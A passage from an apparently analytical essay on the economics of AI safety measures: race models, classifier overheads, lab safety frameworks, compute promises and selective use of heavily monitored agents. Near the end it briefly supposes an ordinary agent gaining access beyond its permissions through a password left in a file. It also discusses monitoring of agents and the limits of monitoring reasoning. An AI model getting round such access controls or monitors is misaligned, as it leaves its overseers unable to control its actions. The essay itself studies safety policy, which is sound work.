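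Price gaps far larger than 10% also persist. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 87% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured ability, yet accounted for only 25% of usage in December 2025. Lisk found that customers were about 15 times as responsive to price changes when choosing between two closed models, or two open ones, as when choosing between a closed model and an open one. A closed lab therefore risks losing more customers to a slightly cheaper closed lab than to an open model at a fraction of the price. Prices also vary widely among closed models. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs 15 times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

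OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 are better evidence for Leike's view. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when the prices of two new models, Terra and Luna, fell by up to 60% and 90% respectively, daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Usage of Sol, a related model without a discount, rose only 1.1-fold. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other labs. The two models had been available for less than three weeks, so their usage might have grown quickly anyway, and people may use more of something when they know a discount will end. But a third of the customers were still using the models in the first days after the discounts ended.

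Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered Luna's list price by about 80% three weeks after launch, when cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on American labs. A lab that can cut its price this far can presumably absorb a safety measure that adds 10% to the cost of serving a model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits one round of software improvements with reducing the cost of serving the model by 20%. A 10% overhead would use up a little less than half of that saving. But rivals make similar improvements, so the lab with the overhead would still have higher costs than they do.

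Du estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.10 years, and that of the middle class every 1.55 years. At those rates, a lab that charges 10% more than its rivals is about eight weeks behind them on price in the cheapest class and eleven weeks behind in the middle class. Du found no such steady fall in price for the most capable models.

A loss of quality can amount to the same tax. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each extra point on an index of model ability was associated with a price about 4% higher. If safety training lowered a model's score by two and a half points, the lab would have to charge about 10% less to offer the same value.

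Customers seem to rely on one model at a time, but not for long. More than half of the companies Demirer and colleagues observed on Microsoft's cloud service used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one. Yet none of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI had each led the market during the year. This suggests that releasing a late or noticeably worse model is riskier for a lab than charging slightly more.

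Leike's 10% limit therefore looks too strict for the most capable models, whose customers already pay large premiums. It is more plausible for cheap, similar models that developers use in bulk. However, the elasticities mostly measure responses within days or weeks, and Leike was worried about the long run.

### Racing to finish first

Price competition depends on customers choosing repeatedly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a contest that only one team can win, by building the first very powerful AI.

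Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity", *e*, measures how much it minds losing to a rival. It is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

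Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e*. But it also adds risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, *n* being the number of teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the added risk balance:

*s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1*

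This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. With *μ* set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, as one might expect. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when every team knows the others' scores, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little in a close race. Labs today publish test results for every major release, so they are closer to this case.

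In this model, the only downside of safety is that a team falls behind in the race. That fits a delayed training run well but a data filter poorly, because a lab can run a filter alongside other work and lose hardly any time. The model leaves out per-query costs, since they begin after the race is over. It also leaves out customers, whose payments might cover those costs.

Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium in small steps, each reducing its safety in response to the others. Some labs' policies leave room for this. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. These companies might weaken their protections if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. According to the news site AiNews, OpenAI's 2025 framework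 says that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements" after a rigorous check. A lab could defend this by arguing that its own safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can use the rival's model, but each subsequent lab could make the same argument.

### When computing gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of computing to the race. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

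*performance = B × (compute for performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra compute helps, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts everyone.

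When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes the world safer only if *θ* is greater than *α ÷ β*. Suppose compute becomes cheap enough for a lab to use twice as much on both safety and performance. This multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16% when *θ* is 1.5 and rise by 19% when *θ* is 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at discounts for a single lab. A very large discount makes everyone safer, because the favoured lab no longer has to worry about rivals and can spend heavily on safety. A modest one can reduce safety, even if it goes to a somewhat more careful lab, because the others may neglect safety to keep up. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that discounts for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work better than changing prices alone.

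These results come from solving the model by computer for many sets of assumptions, so they aren't mathematical proofs. The model also assumes that no lab enters or leaves the race, so it doesn't cover the case where a fixed cost drives a small lab out.

Its treatment of cost is broader than that of Armstrong and colleagues but still leaves out most of the differences between safety measures. It assumes that all safety spending is on compute, so cheaper chips help safety and performance alike, whereas in practice they do little to reduce the cost of human review. It also assumes that the prize doesn't depend on traffic, so a classifier costs the same for a popular model as for an unpopular one. Finally, it uses a single *θ* for every measure, although cheaper compute could make labs better at filtering and worse at monitoring. A filter's share of training compute falls as models grow, which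 suggests a low *θ*, but larger models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning, which suggests a high one.

### Whom the lab wants to satisfy

Both race models assume that a lab gets as much safety as it can for what it gives up. Buck Shlegeris questions this assumption in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Redwood Research works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

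The assumption fits what Shlegeris calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a lab that cares about the right risks but can't slow down much, perhaps because it thinks a less careful competitor is a year behind. It chooses the safety measures that reduce risk most for each unit of lost usefulness. Measures that sacrifice less usefulness help it, and so does a bigger lead, which lets it give up more usefulness for safety.

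The assumption can also fit a lab that cares less about these risks, if well-informed employees can bargain with it. Suppose the employees persuade the invented lab to give up $30 million a year and let them decide how. They could choose the cheap classifier and the filter, which together cost about $24 million, and spend the rest on testing. Because they work there, they can check that the lab keeps its word.

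When a lab is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or employees with no considered view of the risks, it adopts whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk most. Legislators have to choose requirements in advance, and they favour ones that an inspector can check. In principle, a law could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk and leaving the methods to the lab. Shlegeris doubts this will happen, because he expects the real risks to be so high that a government that believed in them would take far more drastic action.

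Whether a lab adopts a measure may therefore depend more on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it than on its price. A filter is cheap, but it relieves little pressure because outsiders can't see it. Anyone with an account can test a classifier, and a delay is easy to explain to a journalist. Under the adoption rule, a lab would choose a $20 million measure that relieves $25 million of pressure over a $4 million measure that relieves $1 million, even if the cheaper one prevents more harm.

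This is a good reason not to assume that labs adopt safety measures in order of cost. But the idea is hard to test, because almost any choice can look like an attempt to please somebody. Testing it requires a separate measure of pressure, such as what regulators or employees were demanding before the lab made its decision.

### Does optional safety research slow only careful labs?

Some people who worry about AI risk think that new safety methods could do harm if no law requires them. Careful labs would adopt the methods and slow down, letting careless labs pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones. The leading lab would then be more careless than if nobody had invented the methods. On this view, money would be better spent on lobbying for regulation than on research.

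The argument applies only to safety methods that are slow or expensive. A 14-day wait before using each new model for research slows a careful lab, but a classifier that uses 1% of serving compute barely affects it. Research that makes safety methods cheaper can also speed a careful lab up. If the invented lab had been running the expensive classifier for safety, switching to the cheap one would free $454 million a year to spend on keeping up with its rivals.

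Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* warns that when safety becomes cheaper, a lab, especially a careful one, may take more risks elsewhere, as some drivers do when they wear seatbelts. In a model of AI competition that the group built with Trager, this extra risk can cancel the benefit of a small improvement. If a lab that cares little about safety is already pushing performance as far as is practical, it can't turn the improvement into more performance, so its risk falls.

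Safety research would then help most at careless labs, the opposite of the first argument's conclusion. But in the model every lab gets the improvement, whereas the first argument is that careless labs would not use it. Under the adoption rule, a careless lab will use a measure if it costs less than the lab itself stands to lose. Lowering the cost therefore leads more careless labs to adopt the measure, but not those that expect to lose nothing.

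### What the rule predicts

If competition determines which costs labs accept, each type of cost should produce a different pattern of adoption. The clearest comparisons are between measures that are equally visible to outsiders, because a lab may accept a high cost to satisfy observers.

| Type of cost | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Labs with large sales build their own filters and tools and keep using them. Small labs borrow them or do without. | Small labs pay for their own as often as large ones, or large labs drop tools they have already built. |
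| Per-run | Labs keep safety training that fits into existing runs or improves the product. They drop separate stages when releases speed up. | Labs keep adding separate stages that lower test scores, with no outside demand for them. |
| Per-query | Labs adopt a check more widely as its overhead falls, and use expensive checks mainly on their dearest models and riskiest traffic. | A lab selling cheap models runs a 10% check on all traffic for a year, while its rivals run none, and keeps its market share. |
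| Review | Staff numbers grow more slowly than traffic and jump after lawsuits or scandals. | Labs hire reviewers in step with traffic when nobody is pressing them to. |
| Delay | Labs wait longest when they are short of chips or rivals are waiting too, and least when a rival is about to launch. | Labs wait just as long whatever their rivals are doing. |

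## What labs have adopted, and whether cost explains it

Judging by the public record, competition only partly explains which safety measures labs adopt. If it were the only factor, nearly all labs would adopt the cheap measures and few would adopt the expensive ones. But some large companies skip measures that cost almost nothing, and in 2025 several labs put expensive checks on their newest models within a few months of each other.

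Most of this record comes from labs' own system cards and safety frameworks. System cards describe a model's abilities and protections, and safety frameworks set out what would make a model too dangerous to release as it is. The broadest outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI.

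| Safety measure | Type of cost | Best published cost | Labs that say they use it, and since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous text out of the training data | One-off | 0.83% of training compute, in a research experiment | OpenAI (2024); Google, in general terms (2025); Meta (2026) |
| Preference and refusal training | Per-run | 1.8% of pretraining compute for InstructGPT | OpenAI and Anthropic (2022); Google and Meta (2023); DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (by 2024); xAI (by 2025) |
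| Automatic checks for weapons-related queries | Per-query | 23.7% of inference, later about 1% (Anthropic); up to 16% of total compute for all safety reasoning (OpenAI) | Anthropic (May 2025); OpenAI (July 2025); xAI (by September 2025); Google's probes (by January 2026) |
| Staff who investigate misuse | Review | None | OpenAI (2024); Anthropic and Google (2025) |
| Outside testing before release | Review, sometimes delay | None | OpenAI and Anthropic (2023); Google (by 2025) |
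| A published safety framework | Review, possibly delay later | None | Anthropic and OpenAI (2023); Google (2024); Meta and xAI (2025) |
| Delaying or shelving a model | Delay | None | OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) |

A lab that doesn't appear in a row may still use the measure without saying so. The dates are approximate for the same reason.

The second row fits the prediction best. Every lab does preference training, which improves the product and uses a training run the lab needs anyway. No lab says it uses the more demanding per-run methods, such as TAR or GRAM, in a product. But nobody has shown that those methods work on the largest models, so labs would have a reason to avoid them even if they were free.

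### Cheap measures that some labs skip

Writing a safety framework takes almost no compute. Ten people paid $400,000 a year could write one in six months for $2 million, a tenth of what the cheap classifier costs the hypothetical lab in a year. Yet Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published no full framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Ability to pay doesn't explain the grades very well either. xAI, now part of SpaceX, got an F, scoring 0.65 out of 4.3. Z.ai has a far smaller budget but got a D-, scoring 0.88. The difference is small, but the index attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, which suggests that regulation can affect a lab's grade more than its budget does.

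A framework becomes expensive when it obliges a lab to hold back a model it could sell. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. All four still publish frameworks, which costs them less than pausing would.

That is the best evidence that competitive cost affects what labs do. But there is also a possible innocent explanation. A pause by one lab may do little good if its rivals carry on, and a lab that believes this would drop the pledge even if pausing did it no harm.

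Labs' decisions about filtering are harder to explain by cost. Filtering is the cheapest technical measure in the table for a large lab, but few labs say clearly that they filter out weapons knowledge, and the Anthropic employee who explained the company's choice didn't mention compute.

### ASL-3 and the first classifiers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called for stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

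Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The company hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore ran classifiers on the model's traffic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Comparing Opus 4 with other Claude models from the same year helps to separate the effect of cost from the effect of the policy.

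| Model | Release | List price per million input tokens | Level | Did the level require the classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | $3 | ASL-2 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | $3 | ASL-2 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3 | ASL-3 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1 | ASL-2 | No |

Anthropic already had a working classifier system when it released Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues used that model to test the first generation of classifiers against attackers. But the policy didn't require classifiers for Sonnet 3.7, and they became a standard protection only when Anthropic released Opus 4 three months later.

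The two models released in May fit either explanation. Opus 4 was more capable, which mattered under the policy, and more expensive, which made the overhead easier to absorb.

Sonnet 4.5 is a more informative case. It cost customers the same as Sonnet 4, but it was more capable and Anthropic released it under ASL-3. Most of the compute saving probably came later, because the cheaper cascade that Cunningham and colleagues describe used a classifier built on Haiku 4.5, which went on sale two weeks after Sonnet 4.5, though Anthropic may have had it internally before then. Anthropic had also reduced false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers, so they annoyed customers less even if they were still expensive to run. On balance, the model's capability explains the timing better than the cost of running the classifiers does.

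Cost may still explain why Anthropic didn't use the classifiers more widely. An overhead of 23.7% on all of its estimated $2.7 billion of inference in 2025 would have come to $640 million, or 14% of its revenue. If the models under ASL-3 accounted for a fifth of that inference, the overhead would have cost $128 million over a full year. The real figure could be quite different, because Anthropic hasn't published that share or the overhead of the classifiers it first used on Opus 4.

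Other labs acted at about the same time. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Molchanovskyi et al., 2025) describes how three leading developers added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic added them in May, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The papers on Anthropic's 1% system and Google's nearly free probes came out in January 2026. If falling costs had prompted labs to adopt these checks, most would have waited until then.

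#### Who sets the threshold

A capability threshold isn't fully separate from cost as an explanation, because the lab sets the threshold itself. About a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The third version of its policy then weakened the company's commitment to pause, a change the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse. A threshold can determine when a lab must pay for a safety measure, but competition can influence where the lab sets the threshold and what crossing it requires.

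Labs also pay for expensive checks where no weapons threshold applies. OpenAI runs its Safety Reasoner on image generation and on Sora 2, its video generator, where it assesses outputs step by step to block unsafe ones in real time. The more likely reason here is fear of bad publicity and lawsuits, since anyone can recognise a fake video of a real person. Cost may also have helped, because making a video takes far more compute than answering a question, so a check that uses the same amount of compute adds a smaller percentage to the total.

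### After the classifiers became cheaper

The most direct statement from inside a lab that cost held back a safety measure comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote that overhead and refusals made the first classifiers less practical to deploy. But they didn't separate the effects of the two, and they were presenting a cheaper replacement, which gave them some reason to stress the old system's faults.

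The clearest change since then is that the classifiers cover more subjects. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers covered two more subjects and a much broader range of biology. If each of the three subjects had needed its own first-generation system, the overhead would have been about 71%, compared with 3% for three systems at 1% each. One classifier can cover several subjects, so the actual reduction was probably smaller, but few labs would accept an overhead close to 71%.

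The danger had also grown. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic would probably have wanted a cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 even if it had cost ten times as much. Because costs fell and capabilities rose at nearly the same time, nobody can tell from the release dates how much each contributed to the classifier's adoption.

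Small models would provide a cleaner test of whether cost explains adoption. A lab that follows only its thresholds won't add these classifiers to a model like Haiku 4.5 while the model remains below those thresholds. If cost was the obstacle, the lab should start adding classifiers to such models once the classifiers are cheap enough, even though its policy doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

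In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to this amount and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, where he helped develop the cheaper classifiers.

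The promise was so vague that outsiders would have struggled to check it even with access to OpenAI's accounts. It didn't say how much compute the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have left most of it until the end. The promised amount was also based on the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of the chips it had then, and its total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 1.25% by the end of the fourth year.

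In August 2024, Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This changed both what the 20% was measured against and what it was for. The original commitment was for research on controlling future systems, whereas the new one could include checks on today's products. The compute behind OpenAI's 16% figure for safety reasoning could count towards the new commitment but not the original.

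The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that OpenAI used nearly as much compute for checks as it had promised for research. The research team had to compete for chips with every other project in the company, and its budget was easy to cut because no product launch depended on it. Safety Reasoner was part of the protection for products OpenAI wanted to sell, including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI kept it, even though it used a lot of compute per query, because revenue depended on those launches and going without it could have meant a delay or a scandal.

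This also suggests that the predictions based on cost type are incomplete, because they don't account for costs that a lab can avoid only by giving up a sale. OpenAI would probably have kept its 20% promise longer if it had been unable to release a model until the team had received its share.

### Governments, lawsuits and bad publicity

Governments can make skipping a safety measure very expensive. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. Anthropic brought the model back with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the case resembles the government's later request that OpenAI limit early access to GPT-5.6.

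A suspension would cost the invented lab up to $19 million in gross profit a week. At that rate, the cheap classifier would pay for itself if it prevented just over a week of suspension each year, while the expensive one would have to prevent about 25 weeks. Government pressure of this kind can make a lab adopt a safety measure it would otherwise reject, but cost still affects which measures are worth adopting.

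The law seems to affect mainly what labs publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded their frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Many of those frameworks still lack measurable thresholds or independent audits. For xAI, the institute's index found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. A company can meet a duty to publish without changing much else. Mistral fits this explanation poorly, since it is based in the EU and came last.

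Liability has had a weaker influence so far, at least for the largest harms. Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it wasn't careless, was still only a proposal in October, when *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) described its growing support. But lawsuits over deaths have multiplied, and both the lawsuits and the publicity seem to matter. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI relaxed its rule on contacting the police, although the cost of reviewing and reporting an account hadn't changed.

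The record on staff pressure is mixed. Two senior researchers left OpenAI, but their departure didn't save its alignment team. Anthropic's employees have more formal power, because the company planned to issue them a special class of shares with votes on limited matters. Outsiders rarely learn about the arguments that staff win before a decision becomes public, so judging employees' influence by resignations probably understates it.

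Customers seem to reward safety mainly when it makes a model more pleasant or reliable to use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says he wants AI companies to compete on safety. The preference training of 2022 comes closest to this. Demand had the opposite effect on Fable 5's biology block, which Anthropic narrowed so scientists could use the model.

### What Anthropic told investors

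When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it had to describe how safety relates to its business. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, says the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

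Anthropic's voting rules make it hard for outside shareholders to force the company to cut spending on safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic can therefore accept lower profits than its investors would like, but it can still lose customers to a rival.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure. The company also warns that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away. The adoption rule includes these same considerations.

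The threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it and its insurers can pay for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's concern that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the company and its insurers could pay only $1 trillion, the victims would bear the other $9 trillion.

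Anthropic also presents its safety positions as a business risk that could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It had already lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million after refusing, in early 2026, to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

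Keeping those two limits was expensive, but published overhead figures would not include the loss. Anthropic could have kept the contract by changing its terms of use, which would have taken no compute. Its refusal is therefore good evidence that the company sometimes accepts a large commercial loss on principle, although refusing may also have won it some goodwill from employees and the public.

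Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing less favourably. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside the company on its own, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model.

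A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company will do about safety. Lawyers list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, and they don't rank the risks by how much each one influences decisions. The company also wants to sell shares. In September, Amodei wrote for a different audience that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The delay itself is more informative than either document. It came just after the share sale, when the company could most easily afford it.

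That delay counts partly against the prediction that labs wait only when their rivals are waiting. Anthropic acted alone, but the delay was short, and the company had already weakened its general promise to pause. Competition seems to have kept the delay short without preventing it.

### What would settle the question

The published costs are too few for a statistical test. In the adoption table, four of the seven measures have no published cost. One of the remaining figures comes from an academic experiment, and another from a model released in 2022. The two labs that have published a cost for checking queries also use different bases. Anthropic reports it as a share of inference, and OpenAI as a share of "total compute", which it doesn't define.

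Labs are also more likely to publish a cost once it is low. Anthropic gave no figure when it launched the classifiers on Opus 4, but later announced the 1% system prominently. It had published the 23.7% figure earlier, but for a research system that it hadn't yet built into a product. If other labs do the same, the published figures will make safety measures look less expensive than they were when labs first decided whether to adopt them. There is usually no public record of measures that a lab considered and rejected as too expensive.

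The Future of Life Institute acknowledges similar problems with its index. It can't verify what companies report, and it can't always distinguish a lab with poor safety from one that discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and answering was one of the 37 indicators. Its experts graded companies on their policies, research and public statements, with no fixed weights. A high grade therefore doesn't mean a lab spends a lot on safety.

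A dated record for each model would be much more useful. It would list the safety measures in use and, for each one, the share of traffic it covered, its overhead and what that overhead was measured against, and its rate of false refusals. It would also include the lab's own assessment of the model's dangerous abilities. With records for a few dozen releases, researchers could look for cases in which only one factor changed. If a check became ten times cheaper while a model's abilities and the law stayed the same, and the lab then extended the check to more traffic, cost would be the likely reason. If coverage grew only when a model crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, the likely reason would be the threshold.

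Internal decision papers would be better evidence still, because they would include the options a lab turned down and its reasons. Labs have little reason to publish these papers, but courts may force them to disclose some. The lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge depend partly on who overruled whom and why, which release dates and system cards don't show.

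## Rules, shared tools and selective use: changing who pays and how much

When cost keeps a lab from adopting a safety measure, others can try to lower the cost or get it paid. These are Christiano's two approaches to the alignment tax. According to an EA Forum entry, reducing the tax means making existing algorithms easier to align, or developing those already easy to align ahead of the others. Paying it means persuading individual labs to bear the cost, or helping a group of labs coordinate so that they all bear it.

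Anthropic made its safety classifiers cheaper to run, which took new research. A lab can also cut costs with existing methods, by saving the most expensive ones for its most dangerous work or by using tools that someone else has built. Laws do little to reduce these costs, but they can make every lab pay them.

### Spending heavily on a small share of the work

The argument that competition rules out expensive safety measures usually assumes that a lab applies them to everything. Imagine a very careful way of running an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), in which several other models check each step. If this made a task 100 times as expensive, no lab could afford it for every customer. Using it selectively would cost much less:

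*added cost = share of work × (cost multiple − 1)*

Doing 0.1% of the work this way would add 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%, to the total cost. The invented lab would pay an extra $198 million a year, compared with $198 billion if it did all its work this way. That is still ten times the cost of the cheap classifier, but it might buy much stronger protection where an error would do the most harm.

Some of that work is easy to identify in advance. An agent that edits the code for training the next model, or moves a large company's database to a new system, can do more damage than one that books a holiday. The rest is harder to find. Suppose 0.1% of the invented lab's work needs the careful method and an automatic selector finds 95% of it. The cost then depends mostly on how much harmless work the selector selects by mistake.

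| Harmless work selected by mistake | Share of all work treated | Added cost | Cost to the invented lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% | $208 million |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 19% | $386 million |
| 1% | 1.1% | 108% | $2.2 billion |
| 5% | 5.1% | 504% | $10.1 billion |

A selector with the same false-alarm rate as Google's probe, which flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, would add nearly 80% to the cost. Cascades can tolerate far more false alarms because their second check is cheap. Here the second stage is so expensive that the selector has to be extremely accurate, and the 5% of dangerous work it misses still gets no extra protection.

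The share also has to be measured in computing, and it can be much larger than the share of tasks. If the dangerous 0.1% of tasks were long programming jobs that each used 50 times as much computing as an ordinary task, they would take up nearly 5% of the total. Multiplying the computing they use by 100 would raise the total by about 470%.

A lab can avoid some of this guesswork by controlling what its agents can do. Companies give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else send a request, so they don't have to predict who would misuse it. A lab could let only the careful agent change training code or a customer's live database, and use ordinary agents for everything else. This fails if an ordinary agent finds another way in, such as a password left in a file. Staff tired of waiting for the careful agent, which is slower, may also give ordinary agents too much access.

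Another option is to sell the careful agent at 100 times the price and let customers decide when they need it. They would probably buy it for work where a mistake would hurt them, but they would have much less reason to buy it when a mistake would hurt other people. Someone planning a cyberattack wouldn't buy it at all. Selective use therefore looks more promising for preventing accidents in a lab's or a customer's own work than for preventing misuse.

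### Tools that one group builds and others use

Sharing works best for one-off costs. A developer that reused the *Deep Ignorance* filter on its own text would only have to run it, which takes about 0.25% of training compute for a model of that size, and wouldn't need to pay experts for labels. A developer that started from text someone else had already filtered wouldn't need to run the filter either.

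Classifiers are harder to share because so much of their cost comes from use. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI released in two sizes under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy it for free. ROOST, a group that supports open safety tools, spent months helping to find out what developers needed, testing the models and writing documentation. It also set up a community where developers can share test results and ways of using such models. Other early testers included the chat service Discord.

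This arrangement spares users most of the development cost. A small company only has to write its own policy, such as a ban on fake product reviews. The free models also did better than GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model, on OpenAI's test of applying several policies at once.

Each user of a free classifier still pays to run it. With a 1,500-token policy, a 300-token message and 400 tokens of reasoning, the classifier processes 2,200 tokens to judge 300. Software can store the processed policy and reuse it, but the model has to reason anew about each message. OpenAI warns that the models take so much time and compute that they are hard to apply to everything on a platform. A small lab that could never have built Safety Reasoner may also not be able to afford to run the free version on all its traffic.

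Each probe works with only one model, so labs can't share probes. But another lab could copy the method from a published paper, which saves research costs.

Attackers can download a shared classifier too. They can try millions of prompts on their own machines, where nobody will ban them, and then use the successful ones against every company that relies on the classifier. A lab that adds private training examples or a second check of its own reduces this danger but pays some of the fixed cost that sharing was supposed to remove.

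Someone also has to pay to develop a shared tool before others can use it. OpenAI had already built Safety Reasoner for its own products, so an open version cost it relatively little. A company has less reason to build a tool that only other companies need, so charities and governments can help by funding such tools.

### Getting labs to pay voluntarily

Persuasion has worked in some cases. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one lab adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff, customers or good publicity. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

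Under the adoption rule, each of these messages increases the pressure on a rival. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He also worries that the strategy works well only if the lab stays near the front, which speeds up the development the lab is trying to make safer. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

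Labs can also agree to act together. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, and that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight. A voluntary accord is weakest where a safety measure is expensive, because a lab then gains more by breaking the accord while its rivals keep to it.

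### What California and New York require

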